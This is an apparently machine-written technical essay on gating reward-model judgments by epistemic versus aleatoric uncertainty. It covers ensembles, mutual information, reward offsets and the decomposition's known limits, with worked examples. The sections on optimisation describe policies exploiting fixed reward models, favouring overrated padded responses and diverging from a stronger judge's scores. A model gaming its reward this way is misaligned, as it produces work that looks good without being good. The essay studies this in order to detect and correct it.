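# Can the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty flag unreliable reward judgments?

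## What makes a reward judgment unreliable, and how is the split meant to help?

Developers of language models need to compare far more pairs of answers than they can ask people to judge, so they have other models do most of the comparing. They use the resulting scores to train new systems, pick the best of several draft answers and rank models. Some of the scores are wrong. One proposed safeguard estimates the uncertainty of each score and splits it into two parts. The epistemic part comes from what the scoring model has not learned, and the aleatoric part comes from real disagreement among people. Developers can then trust scores with high epistemic uncertainty less, or get a second opinion on them. A related safeguard flags answers that are very different from the scoring model's training data.

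### Reward models and judges

A reward model is a language model that developers have trained on human preferences. Each training example holds a prompt x, two responses, and a label for the response that an annotator preferred. The finished model takes a prompt and a response y and outputs one number, the reward r(x, y). Most reward models connect these numbers to the labels through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

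P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so a reward of 2.4 means nothing by itself. Some reward models avoid the issue by reading both responses together and predicting the preference directly.

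A judge is a general language model prompted to score or compare responses, usually against written criteria and often after writing out its reasoning. It needs no preference training, but it is slow. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, timed both kinds of scorer on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 response pairs. Their reward model took 107 seconds, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, took 1,113 seconds to judge every pair. The slower method can be much more accurate. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a scorer favors content over attractive style, DeepSeek-R1 picked the better response 78.9% of the time. A leading reward model at the time did so 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

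Judges also make many mistakes. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human verdicts on 2,205 response pairs in seven languages. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 68.8% of the verdicts, in a setting where always answering "tie" would have matched 47.7%. Stronger models have appeared since, so today's best judges probably match human verdicts more often.

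In all these percentages, a judgment counts as wrong when it differs from the choice of some group of people, so it matters which group is used. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, took 2,885 comparisons on which two experts agreed with each other and two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. If the experts' choices were used as the correct answers, a reward model that perfectly predicted the crowdworkers' choices would be counted wrong on all of that 9.2%.

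### Why optimisation strains a fixed scorer

The hardest cases for a reward model arise when developers train another model, called the policy, against it. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Best-of-n is a simpler method that doesn't change the policy. It draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward.

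Both procedures select for high scores, so they favour responses that the reward model overrates as well as responses that are good. The reward model is fixed once its training ends, but the responses it has to score keep changing. Researchers track this change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from its starting point. Best-of-64 moves it by at most 3.2 nats, the natural unit of the measure. Reinforcement learning usually moves it much further, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that the divergence rises steadily throughout training.

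Inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data are called out-of-distribution. In most of machine learning they occur by accident, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner. Here, optimising the policy against the reward model produces them. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), stronger optimisation may lead the policy to produce more responses unlike any that annotators labelled.

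Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give this a formal limit. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and any one prompt makes a fraction p of all responses admissible. Annotators supply M comparisons, and the policy may move at most K nats. The average gain in true reward is then at most

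s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second term in the minimum comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels carry no information about any others, so a policy has no basis for choosing among responses outside those 2M. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the labels have no more information for further optimisation to use. More data raise this ceiling very slowly. With 300,000 comparisons and the most generous value, p = 1, the logarithm is about 13.3, and ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 15.6. Independence is a harsh assumption, since real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones. Still, when Aouad and colleagues trained real reward models on labels from a much larger one, the square-root-of-a-logarithm shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain.

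The same problem occurs when a judge supplies the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on medical questions with rewards from a weaker judge and had a stronger judge grade it during training. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%.

### What a gate can do

A gate is a rule that uses an uncertainty score to decide what happens to a reward judgment. The mildest action is a penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles, which are sets of reward models trained for the same task. In one variant, the policy's reward was the mean of the models' scores minus their standard deviation, so a response with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would receive 1.5. A stricter gate drops uncertain samples, so the policy learns nothing from them. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison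 of uncertainty methods for reward models, lists published examples of both.

The other two actions bring in new information. Escalation sends the judgment to a stronger judge or to a human. Xu and colleagues keep the reward model's prediction when its uncertainty is below a threshold and replace it with DeepSeek-R1's verdict when the uncertainty is above it. Active learning collects new labels from annotators for the next round of reward-model training.

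New information costs money. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair at $25 an hour, or about $5 a pair, though each pair required five verdicts with written reasons. A gate that escalates half of all judgments is hardly worth having. A useful gate has to pick the judgments where a second opinion would make a difference, and the split is meant to identify them.

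### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) explains the distinction by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds both times. Their uncertainty about the word is epistemic. It comes from a lack of knowledge that a dictionary would fix, just as more training data could reduce a model's epistemic uncertainty. Their uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric because no available information would settle the question. In a model, this is the part of the uncertainty that more training data would not remove.

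Suppose a reward model gives response A a probability of 0.5. Perhaps half of all annotators really do prefer A, and the model has learned that accurately. Or perhaps its training data held nothing similar, and the 0.5 is arbitrary. The two cases need different remedies. Xu and colleagues argue that a stronger judge that generalises better may correct a prediction made in ignorance, but has little to add where people truly disagree, because there is no hidden right answer to find. More labels would not help with true disagreement either, because new annotators would also split evenly. On this argument, only epistemic uncertainty should trigger escalation to the stronger judge.

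The saving could be large, because contested pairs are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual annotations behind two preference datasets and found diverging preferences in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Few of these disagreements came from annotators' mistakes, and more than three quarters involved matters such as length, complexity or a prompt that allowed several readings. A gate that treated all uncertainty alike would send many such pairs to an expensive judge without benefit.

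Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is useful because many decisions can wait or go to someone else. They grant the old objection that someone who must decide now, with the information at hand, should act on the overall probability, whatever the source of the doubt. The objection has little force here because a gate is meant for decisions that can be delayed or handed over.

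A second difficulty is that what counts as irreducible uncertainty depends on what one holds fixed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes of data points overlap but separate cleanly once one more feature is measured for each point. Preferences can behave the same way. If annotators disagree over whether a long or a short answer is better, knowing which kind the user wanted might resolve the disagreement, although another thousand anonymous labels would not. "Aleatoric" therefore means irreducible by more data of the same kind, and asking the user is still a sensible response to aleatoric uncertainty.

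### Four test judgments

Four invented cases show the situations a gate has to handle. In each, five reward models estimate the probability that response A is better than response B.

| Test judgment | Five models' probabilities for A | What people prefer | What a good gate does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Easy and correct | all about 0.95 | A | Uses the score |
| 2. Contested | all about 0.5 | Evenly split | Treats the pair as a tie, without escalating |
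| 3. Unfamiliar | 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.95 | A | Escalates, or asks for a label |
| 4. Confidently wrong | all about 0.95 | B | Escalates, or drops the score |

In test judgment 1 a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the candidates are Canberra and Sydney. Any intervention here is waste.

Test judgment 2 uses a prompt from MultiPref that asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift. Response A is 356 words long and response B is 53, and we can suppose that annotators split evenly between them. The policy should get no reward for moving towards either. The table optimistically assumes that reward models' probabilities match the split. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models are nearly as decisive on pairs where annotators disagree as on pairs where they agree. Even when most annotators had called a tie, one leading reward model gave the response it scored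 higher an average probability of 0.76. This is partly because developers often reduce each pair's labels to a majority vote before training, which removes the disagreement that the model would need to learn.

In test judgment 3, reward models trained on almost entirely English preference data compare two answers in Yoruba. Any Yoruba speaker could see that A is better, so a label or a competent judge would settle the matter. Real cases will not always fit so neatly into the second or third row. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with human coders on text-labelling tasks and found that the models disagreed with each other far more on texts that also divided the humans. Disagreement between models can therefore indicate a contested case as well as an unfamiliar one.

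In test judgment 4, A is a long reply that never answers the user's question, and B is a short one that does. All five models score A far higher because they have learned to favour length. Eisenstein and colleagues show a real case in which every reward model in an ensemble gave a positive score to a wordy reply that failed to respond to the user. The habit comes from preference datasets, in which, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer responses are over-represented among the preferred ones.

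The direction of the length bias varies between reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, comparing a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise or padded to almost three times the length. Length affected the results of all five, but several of the newer models scored the padded answers lower, apparently because their makers had curated the training data against wordiness. Test judgment 4 works just as well with an excessive bias towards brevity, because the danger is that the models share the error. Escalation may not correct it if the stronger judge shares it too. Ten of the twelve judges in the study by Mikhailov and colleagues favoured longer responses more often than humans did.

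The probabilities in the table were chosen to make two comparisons easy. Test judgments 2 and 3 have the same average, 0.5, so a gate that uses only the average cannot tell them apart. The spread between the models does distinguish them, which is the strongest argument for the split. Test judgments 1 and 4 have the same five numbers, so no formula applied to those numbers can separate them, even though the error in test judgment 4 is epistemic in the ordinary sense that better training data would correct it.

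The second safeguard might help there, because it uses different information. A model represents each input internally as a vector of activations, called an embedding, and a gate can measure how far that vector lies from the embeddings of the training data. The gate could catch padded, evasive replies even when all five models agree, but only if those replies lie far from the training data. For both safeguards, the open question is whether the signal carries information about the error of a judgment or describes only the models and embeddings used to compute it.

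## How is the split computed for a preference judgment?

Computing the split requires several predictions for the same pair of responses. In the standard calculation, epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions.

### From entropy to mutual information

Entropy measures how much uncertainty a probability leaves about an outcome. If response A wins a comparison with probability p, the entropy in bits is

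h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A probability of 0.5 gives 1 bit of entropy, 0.9 gives 0.469 bits, 0.95 gives 0.286 bits, and certainty gives 0.

A model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. A limited set of labels is compatible with many values of θ, and each value implies its own probability that A wins. Bayesian statistics describes this with a posterior, a probability distribution over θ given the training data. Nobody can compute a language model's posterior exactly, so M trained models are used to approximate it. Their probabilities that A wins are p₁ to p_M, and the average is p̄. With Bradley-Terry reward models, each p_m is the sigmoid of model m's reward for A minus its reward for B.

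Someone who has all M models, and no reason to trust one more than another, would predict with the average of their probabilities, p̄. Total uncertainty is therefore the entropy of that average, h(p̄).

Now suppose that this person learns the correct θ. More training data could teach them nothing further about the parameters, but they would still be unsure of the label, by the entropy of that one model's prediction. Since they don't actually know which θ is correct, the calculation averages over the models:

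aleatoric uncertainty = (1/M) · [h(p₁) + … + h(p_M)]

The epistemic part is the uncertainty that learning θ would have removed:

I(y; θ) = h(p̄) − (1/M) · [h(p₁) + … + h(p_M)]

This difference is the mutual information between the label y and the parameters θ. It is never negative because entropy is concave, which means the entropy of the models' average prediction is at least as large as the average of their entropies. It is zero only when all the models give the same probability.

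*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) also writes the mutual information as the average KL divergence of the individual predictions from p̄, which shows that it measures disagreement. For a preference, its maximum is 1 bit, reached when half the models are certain of A and the other half are certain of B.

### The four test judgments in bits

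Applied to the five models' probabilities from the earlier examples, the formulas give these values:

| Test judgment | Average probability for A | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Easy and correct | 0.95 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |
| 2. Contested | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Unfamiliar | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4. Confidently wrong | 0.95 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |

In test judgment 3, the five models give probabilities of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95. Their entropies are 0.286, 0.469, 1, 0.469 and 0.286 bits, which average 0.50, the aleatoric part. The average probability is 0.5, so the total is 1 bit, and the remaining 0.50 bits are epistemic. The probabilities don't have to average 0.5 for the epistemic part to be this large. If three models gave 0.9 and two gave 0.1, the average would be 0.58 and the total 0.98 bits, of which 0.47 would be aleatoric and 0.51 epistemic.

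The contested pair and the unfamiliar pair differ only in the epistemic and aleatoric columns. No column distinguishes the confidently wrong judgment from the easy one.

### What the formula was built to choose

The formula comes from active learning, in which a learner chooses the examples that annotators label next. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted to pick the example whose label would most reduce uncertainty about θ. Computing this reduction directly is hard because it requires finding the entropy of a distribution over a huge number of parameters, and updating the posterior separately for every candidate example and every possible label. With 10,000 candidate pairs and two possible labels for each, this would take 20,000 updates.

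The problem can be avoided because mutual information is symmetric. The label is expected to give as much information about the parameters as the parameters would give about the label, so Houlsby and colleagues could work with the entropies of yes-or-no predictions, using the posterior they already had. They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). It selects examples for which the averaged prediction is uncertain but the individual parameter settings give confident predictions.

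In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) applied the same difference to neural networks and called it the epistemic part of the uncertainty. They tested it on small simulated problems with uneven noise. In one, they had plenty of data in three regions and little in between. The epistemic part was high where data were scarce, but total uncertainty did not pick out those places. In another, a system with random movements, the epistemic part peaked in a different corner from the one with the least data, because the movements there were harder to learn. So the measure tracked how much the model would learn from a new label, which need not match how scarce the data are.

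A gate needs to rank judgments by how likely they are to be wrong, whereas BALD ranks them by how much the models would learn from their labels. Wimmer and colleagues point out that Houlsby and colleagues meant the quantity to reduce uncertainty about the parameters, while later work uses it to describe uncertainty about the outcome. The two purposes call for different rankings of test judgment 4. A label for B would be equally unexpected under all five models, so it would give no reason to favour one model over another, and BALD would rank the pair last.

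Even for choosing which examples to label, BALD has had mixed results on language-model preferences. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) found that it did no better than random selection on summaries of Reddit posts, but helped on news summaries from outside the training distribution. One cause was that BALD scores each example separately, so a batch of top scorers can contain many near-duplicates. Only about 70% of the prompts in its batches were distinct. When Melo and colleagues added a term that rewarded variety among prompts, they needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on the Reddit data. The Reddit failure is therefore stronger evidence of a problem with choosing examples in batches than of a problem with the score of any single pair.

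### Where the several predictions come from

The identity works with any set of probabilities, so its result depends on how developers obtain them. The most direct way is to train several complete models from different random starting points. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes such ensembles as the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning, because separate training runs tend to settle on different solutions. The compute required rises in proportion to the number of models, and developers commonly stop at five.

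The stage at which the models start to differ also matters. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size. They could then build some ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining and others whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Few developers could afford to repeat pretraining like this for a large model.

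Sharing almost all the parameters takes less compute. The language model, or backbone, turns each prompt and response into an embedding, and several small networks called heads each turn the embedding into a reward. Melo and colleagues used heads with a few million parameters each and computed the embeddings in advance, so a single graphics processor was enough even for a base model with 140 billion parameters. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used the same design to decide which responses to send for labelling.

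Heads on a frozen backbone all receive the same embedding, so they can differ only in how they use it. *RewardUQ* adds a training penalty that keeps each head close to its own random starting point, which helps stop the heads from converging.

Low-rank adapters fall between these two options. An adapter is a small trainable correction to the weights of a frozen model, and each ensemble member has its own. The members can therefore process the text differently in every layer, but each needs its own pass through the model.

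Dropout requires only one trained model. It switches off a random subset of the model's internal activations at each training step, and developers normally disable it after training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it active and runs the same input several times, so each run gives a slightly different prediction. These predictions are highly correlated, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data. A Bayesian linear head or a Gaussian-process layer can also use a formula to compute a spread from a single model.

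These choices affect the result as much as the input does. Five near-copies of a model would give almost no mutual information on any pair, however unfamiliar. Gillis and Trappenberg describe this problem in BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights and behave almost like a single model. A low epistemic value therefore means little unless the members could have disagreed.

### The spread of raw rewards

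Most work on uncertain reward models computes the standard deviation of the rewards that ensemble members give to one response, instead of this mutual information. *RewardUQ* and Melikidze and colleagues both use this standard deviation to build an interval around the mean reward. *RewardUQ* counts a comparison as confident when the intervals of the two responses do not overlap.

The standard deviation of the models' rewards is meant to measure only epistemic uncertainty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each response has a fixed but unknown reward, and all the randomness is in the label, so any differences between the models' rewards should reflect ignorance of the true reward.

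However, adding the same amount to all the rewards for a prompt changes no preference, so Bradley-Terry training does not determine their absolute level. Suppose one model gives A and B rewards of 2 and 1, and another gives them 12 and 11. Both models have a gap of 1 and predict that A wins with probability 0.73, so the mutual information is 0. The standard deviation across the two models is about 7 for each response's reward. The intervals for A and B therefore overlap almost completely, and *RewardUQ*'s rule would classify the comparison as unconfident even though the models agree exactly on the preference.

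The extra 10 points could be any other offset, and the offset could differ from prompt to prompt. Xu and colleagues note that even infinitely many comparisons would not determine which of the equivalent versions training returns. They conclude that the uncertainty of a single response's reward is ill-defined when the only data are preferences. High variance across the models' rewards may reflect epistemic uncertainty, or only different offsets. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the offsets make the median and minimum of an ensemble's rewards meaningless, since the minimum may just come from the model with the lowest offset.

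In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) show how large the effect can be. They trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and ran them on the four parts of RewardBench. For each pair of responses, they calculated the variance across the ten models in the preferred response's reward and in the gap between the two rewards. The rewards were on a scale from 1 to 20.

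| Part of RewardBench | Median variance of the preferred response's reward | Median variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

If the models' deviations on the two responses were unrelated and similar in size, the variance of the gap would be about twice that of a single reward. It was far smaller, so most of the deviations must have shifted both rewards in a pair together, as an offset does. The models look less certain on Reasoning than on Chat when judged by single rewards, but when judged by gaps they disagree most on Chat and hardly at all on Reasoning. A gate with a fixed threshold on the raw standard deviation would escalate many reasoning pairs on which the ten models almost completely agreed.

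### Centring the rewards or comparing pairs

One remedy is to make the models choose the same level. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty to the training objective:

η · [r(x, A) + r(x, B)]²

Here η is a small positive weight. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes their sum but not the gap between them, so the penalty pushes the sum towards zero without affecting the gap. In the example, the rewards of 2 and 1 and the rewards of 12 and 11 would both become 0.5 and −0.5, removing the false disagreement. *RewardUQ* applies the same penalty to each member of its ensembles and describes the step as crucial but often overlooked. Melikidze and colleagues also centre their rewards, because the heads can drift apart in absolute value. However, the penalty acts only on training pairs, so offsets could still differ on unfamiliar prompts, where a reliable signal matters most for gating.

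The other remedy is to work with pairs throughout, so that the offset cancels before the spread is measured. In 2011, Houlsby and colleagues replaced the hidden quality scores f(u) and f(v) of two items with their difference, g(u, v) = f(u) − f(v), and modelled the uncertainty about g. An ensemble of ordinary reward models can do the same with almost no extra computation if each member's two rewards are subtracted first. Melo and colleagues also convert each difference into a probability before they compute the mutual information.

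That last step changes the result even when there is no offset. Suppose five models give gaps of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for one pair, and 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 for another. The standard deviation is the same for both pairs. The mutual information is about 0.25 bits for the first pair and 0.01 for the second, because all five models assign A a probability close to 1 of winning the second comparison and differ only in how much better they rate it. The standard deviation of the gap may suit a penalty on the size of the reward, but mutual information is a closer fit for a gate when only the winner matters.

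Xu and colleagues use a reward model that reads both responses together. With enough data, such a model has only one correct answer for each pair, so its uncertainty is well defined. They present every training pair in both orders to reduce any bias towards one position. The model's output is usable in the reinforcement learning methods they consider, which need only the difference between a response's reward and the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The drawback is the number of comparisons, since eight responses form 28 pairs, whereas an ordinary reward model would compute only eight rewards.

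Neither remedy is enough for models that output both a reward and a variance for each response. That variance usually represents aleatoric uncertainty, unlike the spread across an ensemble, which is also called "reward variance". *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that preferences alone cannot determine the variance. Doubling all the rewards and standard deviations leaves every preference probability unchanged, so the scale is arbitrary as well as the level. The paper solves this by adding, for individual responses, the probability that the response's quality exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. Together, the two probabilities determine both the reward and its variance.

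## Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Mutual information measures how strongly a set of predictions conflict. The conflict can be sharp even when the models know a good deal, and slight when they know very little. A gate that uses mutual information to measure a model's ignorance will therefore sometimes rank judgments in the wrong order.

### Six properties to ask for

Wimmer and colleagues listed properties that any measure of uncertainty should have and checked the entropy formulas against them. The properties concern the learner's belief about p, the unknown chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers response A. This belief is a probability distribution over p. If it is narrow and centred on 0.5, the learner is fairly sure that people are evenly split, but if it is spread across the whole range from 0 to 1, the learner has little idea what p is. An ensemble approximates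 the belief with a handful of samples, one value of p from each model.

| Property | Does the entropy split have it? |
|---|---|
| No part of the uncertainty is negative | Yes |
| Epistemic uncertainty is zero when the learner is certain of p | Yes |
| Total and epistemic uncertainty are highest when all values of p are equally plausible | Total yes, epistemic no |
| Spreading the belief out around the same average increases total and epistemic uncertainty | Epistemic yes, but total stays the same |
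| Moving the belief towards 0.5 without changing its shape increases total and aleatoric uncertainty | Total yes, aleatoric if the belief is symmetric |
| Moving the belief without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged | No |

The row about spreading the belief differs from the published account. Wimmer and colleagues state that mutual information fails this test too, and later papers repeat the claim, including *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026). Their example compares a belief split evenly between 0.45 and 0.95, which averages 0.7, with a uniform belief, which averages 0.5, so the average changes. When spreading the belief leaves the average the same, total uncertainty cannot change, because it depends only on the average. The average entropy of the individual values falls, because entropy is concave. Mutual information is total uncertainty minus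 that average entropy, so it must rise.

The failure in the last row can mislead a gate. Suppose half the models in an ensemble give A a probability of 0.4 and the other half give 0.6. They disagree about which response is better, and the mutual information is 0.03 bits. For another pair of responses, half the models give 0.8 and half give 1.0. The gap is again 0.2 and every model picks A, but the mutual information is 0.11 bits, almost four times as much. A gate that ranks judgments by mutual information would escalate this second pair first. Its mutual information is higher because a single label for B would prove the models at 1.0 wrong, whereas no single label could rule out either group of models for the first pair.

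### An even bet scores higher than complete ignorance

A learner who knows nothing about p is usually given a uniform belief, in which every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The average of p is then 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The aleatoric part is the average of the entropy h(p) over the whole range:

∫₀¹ h(p) dp = 1 / (2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 bits

Only 0.28 bits are left for the epistemic part, although the learner knows nothing.

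Another learner is sure that annotators are unanimous but has no idea which response they prefer, so it gives p = 0 and p = 1 equal probability. The average is again 0.5, so total uncertainty is again 1 bit. Entropy is zero at both values of p, so the aleatoric part is 0 and the epistemic part is 1 bit, the highest possible value. This learner has ruled out every value of p except two, yet has more than three times the epistemic uncertainty of the learner who has ruled out nothing. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

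The same thing happens with small ensembles. Five models with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover the range evenly and have a mutual information of 0.26 bits. The five models that compared two Yoruba answers in test judgment 3 had 0.50 bits, because most of their predictions were close to 0 or 1. A gate with a threshold of 0.4 bits would escalate the Yoruba judgment and accept the one with evenly spread predictions.

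Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, a later paper by much the same group, acknowledge that statisticians and decision theorists dispute whether a uniform belief should have the highest epistemic uncertainty. One difficulty is that a uniform belief can also express detailed knowledge. Someone might have established that, among pairs of a certain kind, every value of p occurs equally often. For that person, 0.28 bits is a sensible answer. Someone who knows nothing would be given the same distribution, so no formula applied to it can distinguish the two cases. Some researchers therefore represent ignorance with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, but Wimmer and colleagues note that splitting uncertainty into parts is not necessarily simpler with that approach.

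### How ignorance affects the aleatoric estimate

The true aleatoric uncertainty of a pair is the entropy at the one correct value of p. The formula instead averages the entropy over all the values the learner has not ruled out, and most of those are wrong when the learner is ignorant. Under a uniform belief, the estimate is 0.72 bits, while the truth could be anything from 0 to 1 bit. As Wimmer and colleagues note, the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the truth.

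In test judgment 3, Yoruba speakers would agree on response A, so the true aleatoric uncertainty is close to zero. The models' estimate was 0.50 bits, all of it from models that could not judge Yoruba. A gate that treats a high aleatoric estimate as a sign of a contested pair might call this one a tie and discard a clear preference. The aleatoric estimate is informative only when the models estimate p accurately, and a low epistemic estimate does not guarantee that, because the models may share an error.

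Wimmer and colleagues also question whether epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty should add up to the total. Before a learner has seen any data, an ideal measure would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum. If both have a maximum of 1 bit, subtraction leaves an aleatoric part of zero, even for a pair that divides people evenly. As data arrive, the epistemic part should shrink and this aleatoric part should rise towards the correct value. It would therefore be, at best, a lower bound on the aleatoric uncertainty.

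Their experiments showed a different pattern. They trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). For each dataset they used both an ensemble of ten networks and a Laplace approximation, which samples parameters near those of a single trained network. A smaller training set doesn't make an image more ambiguous, yet in three of the four combinations of dataset and method, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew. The epistemic estimates for small training sets were mostly low, even though the classifiers were making many mistakes.

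Another experiment reduced the images to as little as 3 by 3 pixels. The aleatoric estimates rose, as they should, but the epistemic estimates hardly changed in most cases, even though performance collapsed. The experiments used image classifiers, so the size of the effects may differ for reward models, but the averaging that causes the problem is the same for any ensemble.

### What five models cannot express

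A small ensemble can represent only some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, even if its models are perfect samples from the right belief. Suppose the right belief about a pair is a 98% chance that everyone prefers A and a 2% chance that everyone prefers B. The average probability for A is 0.98, so the total uncertainty is about 0.14 bits. All of it is epistemic, because people are unanimous either way.

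Five models cannot reproduce this. If four models give A a probability of 1 and the fifth gives it 0, the average is 0.8, far below 0.98. To reach 0.98, at least one model must give a probability between 0 and 1, and the formula counts the entropy of that probability as aleatoric uncertainty. The aleatoric part is smallest when four models give 1.0 and one gives 0.9. The entropy of 0.9 is 0.469 bits, so the aleatoric part is 0.469 / 5 = 0.094 bits. The epistemic part is then 0.048 bits, the most that any five models can have with that average. At most about a third of the uncertainty can therefore appear as epistemic, even when all of it should.

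Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) worked out the general rule in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. For N models and two possible outcomes, the aleatoric part is lowest when at most one model is uncertain. That model's entropy is at most log(2), or 1 bit, and averaging over the ensemble divides it by N. The boundary of the impossible region therefore lies at aleatoric values of at most log(2)/N, which is 0.2 bits for five models and 0.1 bits for ten.

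The proof for two outcomes is short. If two of the models are uncertain, we can push the more extreme of their predictions slightly further towards certainty and move the other by the same amount in the opposite direction. This leaves the average, and therefore the total uncertainty, unchanged, but it lowers the sum of the two entropies, again because entropy is concave. An ensemble with two uncertain models can therefore never have the lowest aleatoric value for its total. For three or more outcomes, the corresponding claim about the boundary is a conjecture that simulations support. The proof therefore applies to a scorer that chooses between A and B, but a scorer that can also answer "tie" falls under the conjecture.

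The limit matters most for confident judgments. By the same calculation, when five models have a total uncertainty below about 0.38 bits, the epistemic part must be smaller than the aleatoric part. This is the case whenever their average probability for one response is above about 0.93. A gate that escalates only when the epistemic part is larger would never escalate these judgments, even when they are wrong.

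Small ensembles also underestimate mutual information on average, because a few samples rarely show the full spread of a belief. Christensen and colleagues corrected for this by recalculating the score with each model left out in turn. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the disagreement by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of models. This approximation suits predictions that lie close together, and it implies that five models show about four fifths of the disagreement that a very large ensemble would. Developers who shrink an ensemble should therefore readjust the gate's threshold.

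### Why the score shrinks as models grow

Mutual information also tends to fall as the networks in an ensemble get larger, even when the training data stay the same. Fellaji and Pennerath reported this in 2024 and called it the "epistemic uncertainty hole". *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) reproduced the result with ensembles of ten small networks trained on handwritten digits. Widening the networks left their accuracy about the same but lowered the mutual information on ordinary digits, on ambiguous digits and on pictures of clothing, which were unlike the training data. Kirsch calls the effect epistemic uncertainty collapse.

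Kirsch's explanation starts from a case where collapse is certain. Suppose we divide many models into groups and treat each group's average prediction as the output of one large model. As the groups grow, their averages approach the same value, so the disagreement between groups disappears, even though the individual models disagree as much as before. Kirsch showed this with 24 image classifiers, in groupings that ranged from 24 single models to two groups of twelve. As the groups got larger, mutual information on unfamiliar images fell, and it became worse at separating those images from familiar ones.

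A wide network may do something similar internally, because each of its layers adds up contributions from many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles, with most of the disagreement hidden inside its members. To test this, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one by learning which weights to keep for each. Together they recovered most of the mutual information of ten separately trained networks of the same width. Kirsch treats this as consistent with the explanation but not as proof of it. The procedure also pushed the extracted networks to differ from each other, so it may have created some of their disagreement.

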